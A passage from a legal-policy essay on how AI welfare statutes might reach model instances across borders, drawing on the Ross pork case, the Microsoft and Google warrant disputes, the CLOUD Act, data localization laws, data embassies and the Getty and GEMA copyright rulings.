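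Gorsuch replied that nobody has to sell pork in California, and that Californians may decide what they allow into their own shops. Later events partly support him. Companies that fought the law now sell there, but producers can still use crates for pork they sell in most other places. California influences farms in Iowa because it buys so much pork, and its influence extends mainly to the pork it buys.

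The objection is stronger between countries, because a producer in Iowa can at least ask Congress to override California. A Saudi company has no equivalent body to appeal to when the EU sets the rule. Small countries also can't impose their own rules in return, since a developer would rather leave a small market than change its model. Criddle makes a similar complaint about powerful states and blocs.

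Gorsuch's reply works much better for the narrow German rule than for the broad one. If Germany may set conditions for instances that never serve a German, another large market could set opposite conditions, such as barring any company that treats AI systems anywhere as though they had interests of their own. The company could not then sell in both countries. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Ross* left open how courts should handle state laws with conflicting requirements. If both rules were narrow, the company could sell in both markets, but two instances on neighboring machines in Ohio might be treated differently because their users lived in different countries.

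## Microsoft's emails in Ireland and the CLOUD Act: authority over whoever controls the data

A state that sets conditions on conduct abroad has to find out whether companies meet them. In California's case, farmers let inspectors in because they want a certificate. A prosecutor usually can't count on such cooperation, but she can order a company within her jurisdiction to hand over its records. If the company stores them in another country, her power may depend on where the data are or on who can retrieve them. A control test bases authority on who controls the data or system, wherever it is located.

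American courts argued over these two approaches from 2013 until Congress chose the control test in 2018.

### A warrant for an account in Dublin

On December 4, 2013, James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for an email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. They served it on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington State. The warrant covered whatever was within the company's "possession, custody, or control".

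Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but the emails were in Dublin. Microsoft assigned each account to a data center based on the country the user gave at sign-up, without verifying it. A subsidiary ran the Dublin data center, but Microsoft could retrieve the emails from some of its American offices. It declined to do so and asked Francis to quash the part of the warrant that covered them. He refused, and a district judge agreed with him.

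Microsoft won on appeal in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016). The Second Circuit applied the presumption that American statutes have no force abroad. The warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, and the government conceded that Congress had not meant the Act's warrant provision to apply outside the country. The court decided that the provision's focus was the privacy of users' communications. Microsoft would invade that privacy in Dublin, where it would access the emails, so the warrant did not cover them.

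The government had compared the warrant to a subpoena, an order to produce documents. American courts had long enforced subpoenas for documents kept abroad. In *Marc Rich* (1983), the Second Circuit itself had made a Swiss commodities trader produce its foreign business records in a tax investigation. The court answered that Marc Rich had to produce its own records, whereas Microsoft was merely a caretaker for a customer's emails.

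Judge Gerard Lynch (2016) agreed with the result in a separate opinion but found the government's arguments stronger than his colleagues did. He noted that Microsoft's staff could comply from their desks in the United States. He also found it at least as plausible that an invasion of privacy happens where the person lives. He would have seen the case differently if the customer had been an American living in the United States, but nobody had established the customer's nationality. Lynch urged Congress to revise the statute. The full court later split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in place.

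### Google's files in pieces

The Microsoft ruling could be applied only if someone knew where the emails were stored, and Google often didn't know. Google split some files into pieces, called shards, and stored them in several countries at once. Its software also moved data between data centers automatically to improve performance, so a file could change countries between the day investigators applied for a warrant and the day they served it.

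In August 2016 two magistrate judges in Pennsylvania issued warrants for the Google accounts of people who lived in the United States and were under investigation for crimes there. Relying on the Microsoft ruling, Google produced only the data it could confirm was on American servers.

Prosecutors objected that this left them with no country to ask for the rest. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, one government can ask another to collect evidence in its own territory. But Google's data might be in Finland or Singapore one day and in Chile or Belgium the next. Only Google employees in the United States had authority to retrieve it for investigators, so a foreign court could have done little even if the data had stayed in one country.

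Magistrate Judge Thomas Rueter (2017), in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google*, ordered Google to produce everything. He reasoned that copying a file from a foreign server was not a seizure, because the user could still open it and Google regularly moved users' files without telling them. He concluded that the search would take place in Pennsylvania, where the FBI would read the files.

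District Judge Juan Sánchez (2017) upheld the order that August on a broader ground. He reasoned that the warrant provision focused on disclosure, which would take place in the United States. He also doubted that a search was conduct abroad when employees in California directed the foreign servers remotely. By then every trial-level court that had considered the Second Circuit's reasoning had rejected it. For example, in *In the Matter of the Search of Content*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler (2017) ordered Google to produce whatever it could access from the United States.

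These rulings are the closest precedent for AI instances that move. A conversation with a model can move from Frankfurt to Ohio much as a Google file could move from Finland to Chile, in both cases because software moves the data to improve efficiency. The judges avoided the problem of location by relying on where the data was disclosed, which was a single known place.

Such an event is harder to find for an AI welfare statute that focuses on what happens to each instance. Sánchez's remark about remote direction could help a court place the relevant conduct in California instead, but he made it as a secondary point in an opinion about disclosure. A server that returns a file on request is also a poor comparison for one that runs an instance with interests of its own.

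Prosecutors' best argument in the Google case would also be weaker here, because a court could often learn from AWS's logs where an instance had run. A test based on location is inconvenient for instances, but more workable than it was for Google's shards.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the Microsoft case, but before it ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which became law on March 23, 2018. The government obtained a new warrant for the same emails under the new law. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the Court declared the old dispute moot without deciding whether the 1986 statute covered emails stored in Dublin.

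The Act's central provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose communications and customer records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need the same legal process as before, which for the contents of emails generally means a warrant based on probable cause. The duty also covers foreign providers that are subject to American jurisdiction.

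*Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) argues that the CLOUD Act mainly confirmed what courts already held. It traces the rule to 1980s cases about the Bank of Nova Scotia. A grand jury investigating drug crimes had subpoenaed the bank's Miami branch for records held in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade it to produce them. An appeals court weighed the interests of the countries involved and sided with the American investigators.

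Courts call this kind of respect for another state's law comity. Under the CLOUD Act's version, a provider may ask a court to modify or quash an order that would make it break foreign law. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026), the court weighs both governments' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence, and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way.

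The procedure is available only if the customer is neither an American nor a resident of the United States. The foreign law must also belong to a "qualifying" government, meaning one that has an executive agreement with the United States under the Act. Germany and Saudi Arabia have none, so a provider caught between an American warrant and German law would have to rely on the older comity argument, which the Act still allows but which failed for the bank.

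Executive agreements also help foreign investigators. American law normally bars providers in the United States from giving the contents of communications directly to a foreign government. An agreement lifts that bar, so British police can send an order straight to a company in California instead of waiting for American officials to process a treaty request. The U.S. Department of Justice says that an agreement creates no new obligations for providers, and that any duty to comply comes from the law of the country that issued the order.

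More than eight years after the Act passed, the United States has two such agreements, one with the United Kingdom that took effect in October 2022 and one with Australia that took effect in January 2024. CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* describes them as relatively easy deals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists no agreement with the European Union, only announcements about negotiations, which resumed in March 2023. Canada has been negotiating since March 2022.

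Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* reports that the United Kingdom had sent 20,142 requests to American providers under its agreement by October 2024. The overwhelming majority were for intercepting communications rather than obtaining stored data. The paper calls this surveillance without a judge's approval in each case and argues that Canada should suspend its talks.

### Europe's objection, and Europe's own version

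Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign order for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article allows transfers on other lawful grounds, but an American warrant alone is not enough. A provider with a German customer's emails in Frankfurt could therefore risk contempt of court in New York if it refused to disclose them and a fine in Germany if it complied.

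The EU has since adopted its own control test. Its e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 18, 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a provider to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. It covers providers that offer services in the EU, wherever the data is stored. Each provider must name an office or representative in the EU to receive the orders. If a non-EU country's law forbids the disclosure, the provider can object, and a court in the state that issued the order weighs the conflict. Some national courts had already taken a similar approach. Hemmings and colleagues describe Belgian cases in which judges ordered Yahoo and Skype to produce evidence they stored outside Belgium.

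The regulation weakens Europe's objection to the CLOUD Act but does not refute it. France and Ireland, as EU members, have both accepted the procedure by which a French judge can order data from a provider's office in Ireland. The United States has not accepted that procedure for data in Ohio, just as Germany did not accept the CLOUD Act for data in Frankfurt. Each side thinks a state may command the companies it can reach, but wants the other to make an agreement with it first.

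A Canadian case goes further than Microsoft's. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for account data connected to four internet addresses on servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. The servers belonged to OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, and the order was addressed to the French parent. French officials warned the company that a 1968 law made it a crime to send the data outside the treaty process. An Ontario judge upheld the order in September 2025, reasoning that OVHcloud did business in Canada and so was present there. The company then asked a higher Ontario court to review the decision.

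The American warrant went to an American company. But if a state also has authority over foreign companies that do business there, every state where the California company sells access could demand its records on all 10,000 instances.

Both disputes have become diplomatic. In *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) describes the conditions behind Canada's closer digital ties with the EU and asks how Canadians would react if Washington had set them. One condition bars Canadian police and security agencies from using powers over cloud providers that conflict with the other side's rules on government access to data. This would directly affect orders like the one to OVHcloud.

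TechCentral's *US pushes back* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to answer foreign concerns about the CLOUD Act. In a memo dated November 23, he gave them until December 19 to raise the matter, according to EconoTimes. He objected to SecNumCloud, a French certificate for cloud services with safeguards against legal demands from outside the EU, and to the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set sovereignty criteria for cloud providers. Governments hope to adopt the act in late 2027.

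These European measures are a logical response to a test based on who controls the data. Storing data at home gives limited protection if a foreign court can order the company to hand it over, so governments look for a company that the foreign court has no authority over.

### Is data different?

Legal scholars disagree about whether data can fit rules based on territory, and their dispute underlies these cases. Jennifer Daskal's *The Un-Territoriality of Data* (2015) argues that it fits them badly. Data moves quickly, can be in several places at once, and may be far from the person it concerns. Its owner often has no say in where it goes. In a passage that Rueter quotes, Daskal writes that people generally leave those decisions to "computer algorithms". A person's legal protection should not depend on a choice that an algorithm made to reduce delay.

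Andrew Keane Woods disagrees in *Against Data Exceptionalism* (2016). He argues that data sits on physical machines and that courts have long dealt with things that have no obvious location, such as debts, so they can apply ordinary rules of jurisdiction and comity to data as well. The Bank of Nova Scotia cases support him because the judges were already dealing, decades before cloud storage, with foreign records, a company with offices in several countries and a conflict of laws.

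Paul Schwartz argues in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (2018) that which state has a claim over data depends on how a company builds its cloud. Google's network split data across many locations, so no single foreign state had an obvious claim. Microsoft's older system kept each account in a particular region, so Ireland had such a claim. In a third design, a separate company acts as trustee and controls access to the data. Microsoft sold a service of this kind in Germany, since retired, with a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary as the trustee. An American court might have found that Microsoft lacked control of that data.

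Woods seems to have the better argument about the disclosure of evidence. Congress resolved the Microsoft dispute with one sentence that restated an old rule about documents. But Daskal is right that the place of storage can be arbitrary. Under the Second Circuit's rule, Microsoft's customer could have moved his emails beyond the reach of an American warrant by choosing another country from a menu.

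Schwartz's approach fits AI models best. An instance pinned to one German region resembles Microsoft's Dublin account, while a globally routed conversation resembles Google's shards. A legislature could sensibly use location as the connecting factor for the first but would need a different one for the second.

An AI welfare law would have fewer factors to choose from than a privacy law does. When the location of an email seems arbitrary, a court can look to the home of the person whose privacy is at stake, as Lynch suggested. An AI model has no home in that sense. If a statute protects the instance for its own sake, the user's address is irrelevant, and a court can look only to the machine and the people who control it.

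### Records without a rule

The CLOUD Act can require a provider to show what it did abroad, but it does not make that conduct unlawful. Francis had defended the original warrant on the same grounds, writing that it did not "criminalize conduct taking place in a foreign country" and did not involve sending American officers there.

Suppose American authorities want to know how the California company treated its 2,000 instances in Saudi Arabia. Users' conversations with those instances would probably fall under the Act. Its definition of a remote computing service covers offering computer storage or processing to the public, which seems to describe a chatbot service, though Congress wrote the definition in 1986.

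The more useful evidence may be the company's own records of when it shut instances down, what experiments it ran on them, and what its staff decided. These aren't customer communications, so the CLOUD Act's duty may not cover them, but investigators could subpoena them, as in *Marc Rich*. The caretaker argument that helped Microsoft would not help here, because the company would be producing its own documents.

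Prosecutors would first need a crime to investigate. In the example, no American law forbids the treatment, so the treatment would not give them probable cause. But if the company had told investors that it treated all its models well, prosecutors might be able to investigate it for fraud and learn in detail how it treated the instances in Riyadh. They could then charge the company with lying about the treatment, but not with the treatment itself.

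German prosecutors would have a rule to enforce, at least for the 3,000 instances in Germany. If the e-Evidence Regulation covers the company's service, they could order its EU representative to hand over the text of conversations. The regulation generally allows orders for the contents of communications only when the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. Germany's animal cruelty law has long had a three-year maximum, so an AI welfare statute with the same penalty would just meet the threshold.

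The order could also reach logs in Saudi Arabia, but the logs would not bring the Saudi instances under German law. They would be more useful if Germany had adopted the narrower market-access rule, which covers instances that serve German users. German officials might then be able to make the company produce its records on such instances in Ohio. Officials could use a control test in this way to get evidence for enforcing a rule that has some other basis.

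A disclosure rule like the CLOUD Act's would yield little from a company that quickly deletes its logs or never records how it treats its models. A welfare statute would also have to require companies to keep records, like the journey log for exported cattle.

Congress could also use its authority over American companies to regulate their conduct toward any model they control, wherever it runs, but this would require a new statute.

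Other governments already worry about American control over models. In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reported that the State Department had circulated talking points to counter talk of an American "kill switch", after an international backlash against the Trump administration's efforts to control AI companies' models. A government that can command the developer may be able to change or stop instances in countries where it has no authority to send inspectors.

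### Who controls an instance?

The CLOUD Act does not define control. Hemmings and colleagues use cases about similar wording in other laws to distinguish legal control, the right to obtain the data, from day-to-day control, the practical ability to get it. A company that has full control of either kind will probably have to produce the data. They also warn against confusing control in this sense with the GDPR's term "controller", which means whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A cloud operator might have to disclose data under the CLOUD Act even if its customer is the controller under the GDPR.

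With AI models, the ability to produce an instance's records and the ability to change its treatment can belong to different companies.

| Arrangement | Who can probably produce the records | Who can change the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model on its own servers | The developer | The developer, and the customer through its instructions |
| A cloud operator sells access to the developer's model | The operator, the customer for its own logs, and the developer if its contract gives it access | All three, in different ways |
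| A customer downloads published weights and rents chips | The customer, and the operator for whatever it can see | Mainly the customer, though the operator can cut off the chips |
| Someone runs published weights on a private computer | That person | That person |

The second arrangement is the hardest. Suppose the California company supplies the model, a separate American cloud operator runs it in Frankfurt, and a German bank uses it to answer customers. The California company decided how to train the model. The bank writes the model's instructions and decides whether to end abusive conversations. The cloud operator can shut the model down but may never look at how the bank uses it.

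None of these three companies controls every aspect of the treatment, so if a statute put all duties on "the controller", each could claim that another company was responsible. Ohio's bill avoids this by defining an owner broadly, but that could make the operator liable for instructions it never saw. Assigning each duty to the company that performs the regulated act would be fairer. A limit on training methods would bind the developer, a rule about abusive conversations would bind the bank, and all three might have to keep records of what they did.

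A foreign subsidiary would not necessarily put records beyond an American court's reach. If the California company put its Saudi instances under a Riyadh subsidiary, the court would ask whether the parent could still obtain the records. A subsidiary also operated Microsoft's Dublin data center, yet staff in the United States could retrieve the emails. The records would be harder to reach if someone independent, such as a trustee, held the only keys, but that arrangement would also limit the developer's power to improve the instances' treatment.

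A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up almost all control over who runs it and how. Anyone can download the weights, and the developer usually can't see who is running the model, let alone stop them. It might put welfare conditions in the license, which would give it some legal control, but a right to sue strangers in Saudi Arabia is much weaker than the ability to change how they treat a model.

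A state could still reach some of these users through the cloud operator. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records and help enforce rules on computing. In their data, American companies operated 56 percent of the projects outside the United States that reportedly involved AI, measured by investment value. An operator that only rents out chips may have little to report beyond the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours of use, especially if the customer encrypts its data. But it could cut off a customer that broke the rules.

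If a Saudi company runs a model's published weights on its own chips in Riyadh, no American developer or operator controls the model. Saudi Arabia then has authority under both a control test and a territorial test, and in the example it has no rule on AI welfare.

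## Data localization laws and data embassies

Data localization laws require data to be stored or processed inside a state's territory. Some governments use them to try to gain the same authority over data that Saudi Arabia has over chips in Riyadh. These laws make it easier to tell from a server's location which law governs a model. Data embassies make it harder, because they are data centers in one state where another state's law or immunity applies by agreement or statute.

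### What has to stay at home

Russia has had a localization law for its citizens' personal data since September 2015. A company that collected such data had to record, store, update and retrieve it in databases in Russia, but could keep a copy abroad. The communications ministry indicated at the time that the law could bind foreign companies that aim their services at Russians, according to Winston & Strawn's *Clarification on Russia’s New Data Localization Laws* (2015).

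An amendment turned this duty into a ban on July 1, 2025. When collecting Russians' personal data, companies may no longer carry out those steps in foreign databases, except for purposes such as journalism and court proceedings. Lawyers are unsure how much this changed. B1's *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025) warns that companies may no longer be allowed to hold the data abroad, even after storing it in Russia. SEAMLESS's *Toughening the requirement for localisation of personal data* (2025) argues that the ban covers only the moment of collection, such as when someone fills in a registration form, because the legislature did not change the rules on cross-border transfers.

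The fines are small for a large company. According to the law firm Lidings, the maximum is 6 million rubles for a first violation and 18 million for a repeated one. The larger fine was worth less than $200,000 in October 2023. That month www1.ru (2023) reported new cases against Google, Spotify and Airbnb, among others. The regulator said about 600 foreign companies had complied, including Apple and Microsoft.

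India has two localization rules, both different from Russia's. Companies that keep their accounts electronically must have an up-to-date backup on a server in India, but the originals can be anywhere. Since 2018, the Reserve Bank of India has also required companies to store payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but they must delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within a day. The Reserve Bank can impose a stronger sanction than a fine. In 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India for failing to comply, and the bar lasted almost a year.

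Suppose a state applied each of these rules to conversations with an AI model.

| Rule | What must be at home | What may happen abroad | Could the instance run abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, company accounts | A current backup | Everything else | Yes |
| India, payment data | The only lasting copy | Processing, for up to a day | Yes |
| Russia, personal data | The first recording and storage | Later transfer and use, on SEAMLESS's reading | Probably |
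| A full ban on processing abroad | Storage and processing | Nothing | No |

Under Russia's rule, for example, a company could save a user's question on a server in Moscow and then send it to an instance in Ohio. Under India's payment rule, the instance could run in Ohio as long as the transcript was back in India the next day. These laws protect people by controlling where records about them are kept. A law to protect the instance would have to control where it runs, so only a ban on processing abroad would help.

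Russia's State Duma adopted an AI law on July 8, 2026. Denuo (2026) reports that the final text dropped a proposed ban on cross-border AI services. The law creates two labels for large models from Russian developers, "sovereign" and "national". Lidings' *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* lists local processing of users' queries among the conditions. The first provisions took effect in September, but the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* reports that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties.

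### Regional processing as a product

Some of the regional options that AI companies sell cover only data storage, while others also cover processing, and localization laws differ in the same way. When OpenAI introduced European data residency in February 2025, organizations using ChatGPT could have their content stored in Europe. Developers using its API could have their requests processed there, so only their option determined where an instance of the model ran.

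The price difference of about 10 percent at Anthropic and AWS is only a rough guide to what a processing ban would cost, because companies set these prices for large regions where they already have plenty of chips. Confining processing to one smaller country could cost much more, and in most countries the company would have had no cloud chips to rent.

### Which states have chips to regulate

In their 2023 census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found cloud regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Only 30 of those countries had regions with AI chips for rent. The United States and China hosted 49 of the 101 such regions.

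Lehdonvirta and his co-authors sort the 30 states by what their chips can do. Seventeen, including Germany, had chips suited to training large models, while the other 13, including Saudi Arabia, had only older chips. The census left out companies' private clusters and Google's own chips, and companies have built a great deal since, so more states almost certainly host AI computing now. Many states probably still host very little.

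A state with training chips could require an audit before a developer starts training there, and a state with only older chips can still decide which finished models may run on its territory. As a welfare rule, either state could forbid data centers to load a model until its developer shows that it will treat the instances properly. The state would first need to know where the data centers are and what they do. Norway already requires data center operators to register and report basic details of their capacity and workloads.

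A state without chips has nothing to inspect. If it passed a localization law, the developer would have to build or rent a data center there or stop serving the country. The developer might provide a data center for a large market, but would probably withdraw from a small, poor one.

### Keeping the German instances in Germany

Suppose Germany required the California company to process every request from a user in Germany on chips in Germany. The company could no longer use its easiest way of avoiding the German welfare statute, which is to send these users' conversations to Ohio. Each of these conversations would stay under one law as long as the user stayed in Germany, and German inspectors could visit the machines.

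The rule would not help instances that serve people elsewhere. If all 2,000 instances in Saudi Arabia serve Saudi users, they stay where they are, and the company can treat them as before. The same is true of instances in Ohio that serve Americans.

Germany probably couldn't pass this rule alone. Since 2018, EU law has barred member states from requiring that non-personal data stay on their territory unless public security justifies it, and the EU's privacy law protects the free movement of personal data between members. AI welfare is hard to present as a matter of public security. The EU could require processing inside the Union, but a conversation could then move from a server in Frankfurt to one in Dublin and no longer be under German law, so the EU would also need a common welfare statute.

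A national rule would also leave chips idle. If German users have 3,000 conversations open in the afternoon and 500 at night, the company needs enough German chips for the afternoon. At night it could use the idle chips to serve American requests, but the German statute would protect the instances serving those requests too, so a company that wanted to avoid the statute would leave the chips unused. If many countries passed such rules, the company would need spare capacity and a copy of the weights in each. The copies take little storage but give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

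### What inspectors would read

Governments also use localization to gain access to people's data. In 2018, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a data center run by a state-owned company to comply with Chinese law, and began storing the encryption keys in China. Chinese authorities could then demand an account's contents under Chinese law without asking the United States for help. The Russian government has kept a register of data centers since March 2026. *Sovereign Intelligence*, by the Ukrainian advocacy group Ukraine Crisis Media Center, describes the register as a means of state control.

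An AI welfare statute could create the same risk even in a state that meant well. To check whether a company lets users abuse its models, an inspector would have to read what users wrote, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. A government that wanted to read those conversations could cite the model's welfare as its reason.

Some rules would need much less access. An inspector could check compliance with a limit on shutdowns or experiments from the company's logs, without reading any conversations. For a rule on abuse, an independent auditor could read a random sample of conversations with the names removed and report only totals to the government. Localization makes most sense as a welfare tool if the state already has a welfare rule, courts that can restrain its inspectors, and good reason to expect companies to move their instances abroad. Without a welfare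 rule, localization only gives the government more access to users' data.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonia later decided to keep backups of its most important records abroad. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten sets of data, including the population, land and business registers. The backups are in a data center in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two countries signed in June 2017.

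The agreement's text appears in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. Luxembourg's officials, including police officers and judges, may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, which is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg may not search or seize the data, which count as Estonian state archives. Estonia's equipment there is immune from all legal process.

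"It's our territory, our jurisdiction," Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019). The agreement doesn't go that far. None of its articles makes the room Estonian territory or replaces Luxembourg's law with Estonia's. Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the center is not legally an embassy and that the main treaty on diplomatic relations does not apply to it. (Even an ordinary embassy stands on the host state's territory, and its diplomats must respect local law.)

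Luxembourg gave up its power to enforce its law inside the room. Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, argues that such an arrangement lets a state exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), she describes it as a special treaty regime that gives the data center diplomatic status. Sovereignty in this sense means Estonia can run its systems there without interference from Luxembourg, but it does not settle which state's rules apply to everything that happens on the servers.

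If Estonia ran an AI model in that room and Luxembourg had an AI welfare statute, the statute might apply, but Luxembourg's inspectors could not check compliance. A private company could not easily get the same protection from inspection, because the agreement covers Estonia's own data and systems and forbids using the premises in ways incompatible with that purpose.

An ordinary data center abroad has no such protection. Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research company Gartner, said that backups in a foreign cloud region remain fully subject to the host country's courts, laws and warrants (Allan, 2026, *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*).

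### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia has proposed going further than Luxembourg by letting foreign law apply inside some of its data centers. In April 2025 its communications regulator asked for comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which does not regulate AI despite its name. The draft would create three kinds of "hub", each a data center or a separate part of one. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* and Al Tamimi & Company (2025) describe them as follows.

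| Hub | Who would run it | What it would need | Who would govern it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and services | An agreement between the two states | The foreign government, with immunities set by the agreement |
| Extended | A foreign operator | An agreement between the two states | The foreign state, which must make sure the operator complies with the law |
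| Virtual | A service provider with Saudi approval | An agreement with the provider or an approval | For customers' content, the designated state where the customer lives or is incorporated |

The regulator's notice, CST (2025), presents the extended and virtual hubs as a way for large AI and cloud companies to serve customers around the world from Saudi Arabia. A lawyer quoted by Morgan Lewis (2025) calls the plan an alternative to localization, which she says is often burdensome. A company could use Saudi data centers without giving up the legal protections its customers have at home.

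Saudi Arabia would keep the power to act in a virtual hub if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might harm the Kingdom or another state. Its Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security, but the hub's special rules would then last at least another 120 days so that customers could move their data. Estonia's position in Luxembourg is much safer, because either side must give 24 months' notice to end their agreement.

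The Saudi draft does not appear to have become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says it has not been enacted, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* still called it a draft in late August 2026. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018, and Monaco opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021.

In her Internet Policy Review article, Nighat doubts that such hubs give states much real independence. She points out that the Saudi hubs would rely on American chips, cloud platforms and software. An American court might therefore still order an American operator to produce records from a hub governed by German law. Legal immunity also can't protect the building from physical attack. In March 2026, drones hit AWS data centers in the Gulf region.

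### Which law would apply in Riyadh?

Under the draft law, the 2,000 instances in Saudi Arabia could gain legal protection without the Saudi government passing a welfare rule of its own.

If Germany and Saudi Arabia agreed on an extended hub under German law and the company ran its instances there, Criddle's objection to imposing foreign norms would be much weaker, because the Saudi government would have consented. But a company that wanted to avoid the German statute would look for a hub under the law of a state without a welfare rule, or stay in an ordinary Saudi data center.

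In a virtual hub, the governing law would depend on the customer. If a German bank and a Kenyan airline both used the model, German law could govern the bank's content and Kenyan law the airline's, even on the same chip. AWS's log would record only that both conversations ran in Saudi Arabia. To find out which law applied, a regulator would also need to know who the customers were, where they were incorporated and which state's law the provider had designated for each.

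Even then, the German statute might not protect the bank's instances. The draft applies foreign law to "customer content", which includes software, data and text that customers store or process through the hub. The bank's conversations fit this definition, but the weights belong to the California company. If a court decided the running model was not the bank's content, Saudi law would govern how the company treated it.

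The German statute could also protect only instances "in Germany", in which case a judge applying German law to a server in Riyadh would have to conclude that the statute didn't cover it. The German legislature could solve this by extending the statute to any data center where German law applies by agreement. German authorities might then be able to enforce it, because the draft would give the designated state powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement over customers' content, powers that states rarely grant each other on their own territory.

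A data embassy could also weaken a welfare statute. If the data center in Frankfurt had the same immunity as Estonia's in Luxembourg, German inspectors could not enter it. The company couldn't get this immunity just by registering in another country, the way a shipowner can change flags, because Germany would have to agree. Germany could refuse, or insist on an exception for welfare inspections. A state that granted the immunity before passing its welfare statute would have more difficulty. Luxembourg, for example, would have to get Estonia's approval for each inspection, negotiate an amendment, or give notice and wait two years.

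## Where AI models are trained: copyright cases and developers' choice of country

Two states can agree on which law governs a data center in Riyadh, but neither routing nor an agreement can change where a developer trained the model. Copyright courts have already had to decide whether one country's law covers a model trained in another. Developers copy huge numbers of texts, images or songs to train a model, and a country's copyright law generally applies only to copying within its borders. If a company did all its copying in Texas, a German court would need to find something else in Germany that German law covers.

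The weights are the obvious link between a model and a country where it runs, because any data center that runs the model has to store them. In the copyright cases so far, the weights have been a sufficient link only when the court found that they contained the copied works.

### Getty Images and a model trained abroad

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped around 12 million Getty images to train the model, according to Shoosmiths' *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

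Getty's main claim could succeed only if some of the training took place in the United Kingdom. In 2023, Stability asked the High Court to throw it out before trial. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the judge saw strong support for the view that no training had happened in the country, but she let the claim go ahead, partly because some of Stability's staff worked there and the evidence had gaps and inconsistencies.

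At trial, Getty conceded that it had no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped its training claim in its closing arguments. Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the claim in an order recorded in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She insisted that the order mention that Getty had abandoned the claim, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided it.

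The case is therefore poor authority for the idea that training abroad is safe under English law. But it shows how hard it can be for an outsider to prove where a company trained a model, since Getty gave up only after what Smith called "vast expense".

Getty also dropped a claim about images that British users had generated, after Stability blocked the prompts. That left a claim based on imports. British law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy", and an imported article can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights met this test. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty did not claim the weights stored its photographs.

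Smith rejected the argument. The evidence was that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's works (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, describes this finding as central to the decision. An article that had never held a copy could not be an infringing copy, even if its developer had copied photographs without permission in making it.

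Smith called this point novel and important and allowed Getty to appeal on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported in November that Getty was about to argue the appeal.

### Song lyrics in Munich

A week after the English judgment, a court in Munich reached a different result about OpenAI's models. The claimant was GEMA, a German collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerned the lyrics of nine German songs.

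GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics or chorus were. They turned off web search in the custom versions they used, so the answers had to come from the model. The answers contained changes but were close enough to the originals to convince the court that the models had memorized the songs. A model has memorized a text when the text itself, and not just general patterns, can be recovered from its weights after training. Researchers suspect that this happens mainly when the same text appears many times in the training data, as popular lyrics do.

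The court held that a memorized text is a copy under German law, because the weights fix it physically and a user can make it visible with a prompt. GEMA did not have to identify which weights held which song. German law lets developers copy works to analyze them, but the court held that this exception covers preparing the training data, not lasting copies in the model.

OpenAI ran the models on servers in several European locations, including one in Germany. The court applied German law because GEMA sought protection for German territory. The court's order does not depend on where OpenAI trained the models.

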